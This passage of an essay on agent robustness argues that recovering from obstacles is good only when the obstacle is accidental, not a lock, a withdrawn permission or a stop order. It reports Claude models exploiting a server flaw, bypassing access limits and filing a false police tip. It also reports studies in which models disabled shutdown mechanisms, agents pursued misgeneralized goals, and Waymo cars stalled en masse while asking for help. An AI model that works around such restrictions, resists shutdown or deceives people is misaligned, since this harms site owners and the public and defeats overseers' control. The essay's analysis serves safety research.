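Some obstacles are deliberate, so an agent's recovery rate is a good measure only when the agent ought to recover. A locked door, a withdrawn permission and a human order to stop are all perturbations under Anderson and Perlis's definition, because they lower a system's measured performance. Restoring that performance would mean getting past the lock, acting without permission or carrying on after the order.

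### A locked door as a perturbation

Suppose delivery robots score 0.70 points per step in normal operation and nothing while a locked door blocks their route. One robot forces the door and is back to normal after 20 steps. Another calls the caretaker and waits 300 steps. Measured by area, the robot that forces the door loses 14 points and the one that waits loses 210. A robot that obeys an order to stop with 10,000 steps left loses 7,000.

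The metacognitive loop's general strategies include asking for help and giving up, so it can respond to a locked door without forcing it. But its formula for ranking repairs (cost times the chance of failure, presumably with the lowest score first) could still rank force above asking for help. If asking the caretaker costs 5 and has a 0.7 chance of working, it scores 1.5. Forcing the door, with a 0.95 chance of working, ranks ahead of asking if the designer sets its cost below 30. Removing a forbidden repair from the list would therefore be safer than trying to prohibit it with a high cost.

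The definition is partly defensible because it allows a return to the "desired" level of performance instead of the expected one. If the robot's owner orders it to stop, the desired level becomes zero, and the robot reaches it by stopping. The locked door is a harder case, because the owner still wants the parcel delivered but somebody else wants the door shut.

When somebody has locked a door on purpose, a system's best option may be to do nothing. Anderson and colleagues wrote that, for a system facing a barrier perturbation, "doing nothing is not a valid option". That is right for their example of an unknown word, but it may not hold for a deliberate barrier.

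### Claude and the restricted websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on the web. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

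Claude recovered well if the only measure is whether it got the data. An overloaded server and an unpaid fee can both keep an agent from the page it wanted, but it makes sense to look for another way in only when the server is overloaded. The agent can often tell which problem it has. For example, web servers have separate codes for "service unavailable" and "forbidden", so the error message may show the cause.

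IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send a police department a tip about a homicide. In the tip, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields empty. A rule about respecting obstacles would not have prevented this, because the website accepted the form. The model needed to recognise that the site was real and that a false tip could do harm.

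Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, which IANS describes more loosely as restricting some types of access during testing. The company had already added a classifier after more serious cybersecurity incidents earlier in the year. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier monitors for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the decision to stop isn't left to the model doing the task.

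There is some reason not to let the model alone decide when to stop or ask. When Anthropic assessed the cybersecurity incidents, it found that the models never went beyond trying to solve the exercises they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

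Tests may also misrepresent how often agents ignore restrictions. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. In the evaluations, agents encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

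Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This may be because an agent that believes a test measures persistence treats a restriction as part of the puzzle. If Claude behaves similarly, Anthropic's evaluation cases may overstate how often it would ignore a restriction at work. The websites in those cases were real, however, so ignoring a restriction could still have affected their owners.

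### Recovering towards the wrong goal

Claude was at least pursuing the tasks it had been given, but a system can also cope skilfully with a change while pursuing a goal its designers never intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end, often passing the coin.

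Greater perturbation tolerance would not have helped. If a wall had blocked the route, a more tolerant agent would have found a way around it and still ignored the coin. A monitor trained on the agent's past behaviour would have flagged nothing, because the agent reached the end of the level as usual. A monitor that checked for the reward would have caught the error, but many systems receive no reward signal once they are in use.

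Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found the same pattern elsewhere in 2022. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent followed it and collected penalties. Asking for help can also become a misplaced habit. The researchers gave a language model examples in which it asked the user for unknown values before working out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it often still asked a pointless question, such as what 6 was.

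Variety in training reduces the problem, but only if the training gives enough weight to the cases that distinguish the intended goal from the accidental one. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1 per cent of training levels, and an agent that always runs to the end scores 0 on those levels and 1 on the rest. Its average score is 0.99, so training that stops slightly short of the best possible average could produce this agent. An alternative is to judge the agent by its worst regret, where regret is the difference between its score on a level and the best possible score on that level. This agent's worst regret is 1, the maximum possible.

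Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this difference in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In their formal setting, training that nearly maximises average performance can still produce the wrong goal, but training that nearly minimises worst-case regret cannot. In their grid-world experiments, ordinary domain randomization produced misplaced goals. Regret-based methods did better but did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. The guarantee also covers only the levels that the designer's generator can produce, so it has the same limit as an uncertainty set.

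### Giving up and calling for help

The original proposal let a system give up on a task. Anderson and colleagues also suggested that the system could enter a "safe" state, where it would harm neither itself nor anything else, and call for help. They thought this alone would significantly improve on the systems of 2006. In 2008 the team added that greater autonomy may not suit every domain.

These replies show that the team did not want recovery regardless of the consequences. However, they offered the safe state for "a problem it cannot address", and Claude's trouble arose because it could address the problem. A loop that asks for help only after its own repairs fail would try to force the door before contacting the caretaker. To respect a restriction, it has to check whether an action is allowed before working out how to do it.

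The remark about domains is too coarse to settle when a system should stop or ask. A designer could reasonably give a Mars rover more freedom than a hospital robot, but Claude's cases all arose in web browsing, where an agent should retry on one page and stop on the next. The condition about harming nothing else is more useful. A designer could apply it while the system is carrying out a repair, as well as after it gives up.

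### Agents that accept interruption

A learning system may come to treat human intervention as another obstacle. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to prevent this. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot may learn from this to stay inside even in fine weather.

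Whether a robot learns to avoid a task that people interrupt depends on how it learns. Suppose it gets a reward of 6 for sorting indoors, 10 for fetching from outside and 0 for an interrupted trip, and rain interrupts half its trips. SARSA, which Anderson and colleagues also tried on their grid, estimates the value of a step from the action the agent actually takes next. It would value going out at ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, less than the 6 for sorting, so the robot would stay indoors. Q-learning uses the best action available next, even if someone forces the robot to take a different one, so it would keep the value at 10 and the robot would still go out.

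Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and showed how to modify SARSA so that it is too. This holds only if the designer treats an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions. If the robot instead records being carried indoors as an ordinary consequence of going out, it will learn to avoid going out even with Q-learning. The proof concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions, but an agent that can plan may work out, without ever having been interrupted, that an off switch would keep it from finishing its task.

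Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave such an agent a reason to leave the switch alone in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let *U* be the value of a proposed action to a person, which the agent does not know for certain. The agent can act, which is worth the average of *U*, or do nothing, which is worth 0. If it lets the person decide, the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive, so the result is worth

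the average of max(*U*, 0),

and this is never less than either alternative, provided that the person judges correctly.

For example, a refund might have an 80 per cent chance of being right, which is worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance of being a mistake, which is worth −30. Issuing it without asking is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Asking first is worth 8, because the person would stop a mistaken refund, so the agent should ask if the delay and the person's time are worth less than 6. If the agent is 99 per cent sure, asking adds only 0.3. An overconfident agent therefore has little reason to ask, and one that has learned the wrong goal may be overconfident about the very actions that a person would forbid.

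Language models do not reliably accept interruption. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models simple problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere with it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. On their account, the models mainly needed to be told which instruction took priority, and a designer can do that. It would still be unwise to rely on a shutdown mechanism that works only when the instructions are well written.

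### The power cut in San Francisco

Stopping and asking also cause problems, which can get much worse when many systems stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in parts of the city and that the company paused its service that evening.

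Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may occasionally ask a human for confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked well enough in smaller power cuts. During that Saturday's power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed replies added to the congestion.

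Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose ten people answer requests from cars, and each can handle two a minute, for a total of 20. At 15 requests a minute, they keep up. At 30, the backlog grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. Each car is doing what its designers wanted a cautious car to do, but they expected requests to arrive more or less independently, and a power cut produces them all at once.

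Where a system stops also matters. A car parked at the kerb is in a safe state, but one that waits for an answer at a junction may block an ambulance. When Waymo paused its service, it directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles. An aircraft can't pull over, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. That is plausible, but the company does not report how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited or how many stalled, so outsiders cannot judge how much the cars contributed. Waymo mainly responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example above, halving the requests from 30 to 15 a minute would prevent the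 backlog. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures. Like the Grand Challenge teams, Waymo's engineers learned from a failure what to change and made the repair themselves.

### What a fuller definition would specify

The definition of perturbation tolerance needs to distinguish between changes a system should overcome, changes it should respect, and changes it should refer to a person.

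| Response | Suitable changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Overcome it | accidents and faults that the system may repair or work around | a worn wheel, an overloaded server, a fallen branch |
| Respect it | limits set by someone entitled to set them | an order to stop, a withdrawn permission, a fee for access |
| Refer it to a person | changes whose purpose is unclear, or repairs that could do serious or permanent harm | a door that someone may have locked by mistake, a refund that may be wrong |

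One could then define perturbation tolerance as the ability to return quickly to the best performance the system's current permissions allow. While the door is locked, that means the best the robot can do without going through it. The robot that waits for the caretaker no longer loses points for waiting, though it may lose some if it could have delivered another parcel in the meantime.

The designer would also have to specify whose orders count. A robot should probably stop if a stranger shouts that it is about to hit someone, but it should not hand over a parcel just because a stranger tells it to. A web page may contain instructions from an attacker, so an agent cannot treat every instruction it reads as an order. Permissions can also conflict, as when an owner orders a robot into a room that a tenant has closed.

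A system that stops to ask for help needs a safe place to wait, a limit on how long it waits and a rule for what to do if nobody answers. A delivery robot can return to its depot, but a car at a dark junction has to decide within seconds. The people who answer also need enough capacity to handle requests from every machine at once.

Tests would have to count needless stops as well as ignored restrictions. An agent that meets 50 accidental obstacles and 50 deliberate ones would handle half of them correctly whether it worked around every obstacle or stopped at every one. Telling these two behaviors apart would require separate error rates for accidental and deliberate obstacles.

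This again relies on the designer's foresight, which Anderson and Perlis hoped to need less of. But unlike worn wheels and fallen branches, restrictions are imposed by people, who can also label them with a sign on a door, an error code or a signed order that a machine can check.
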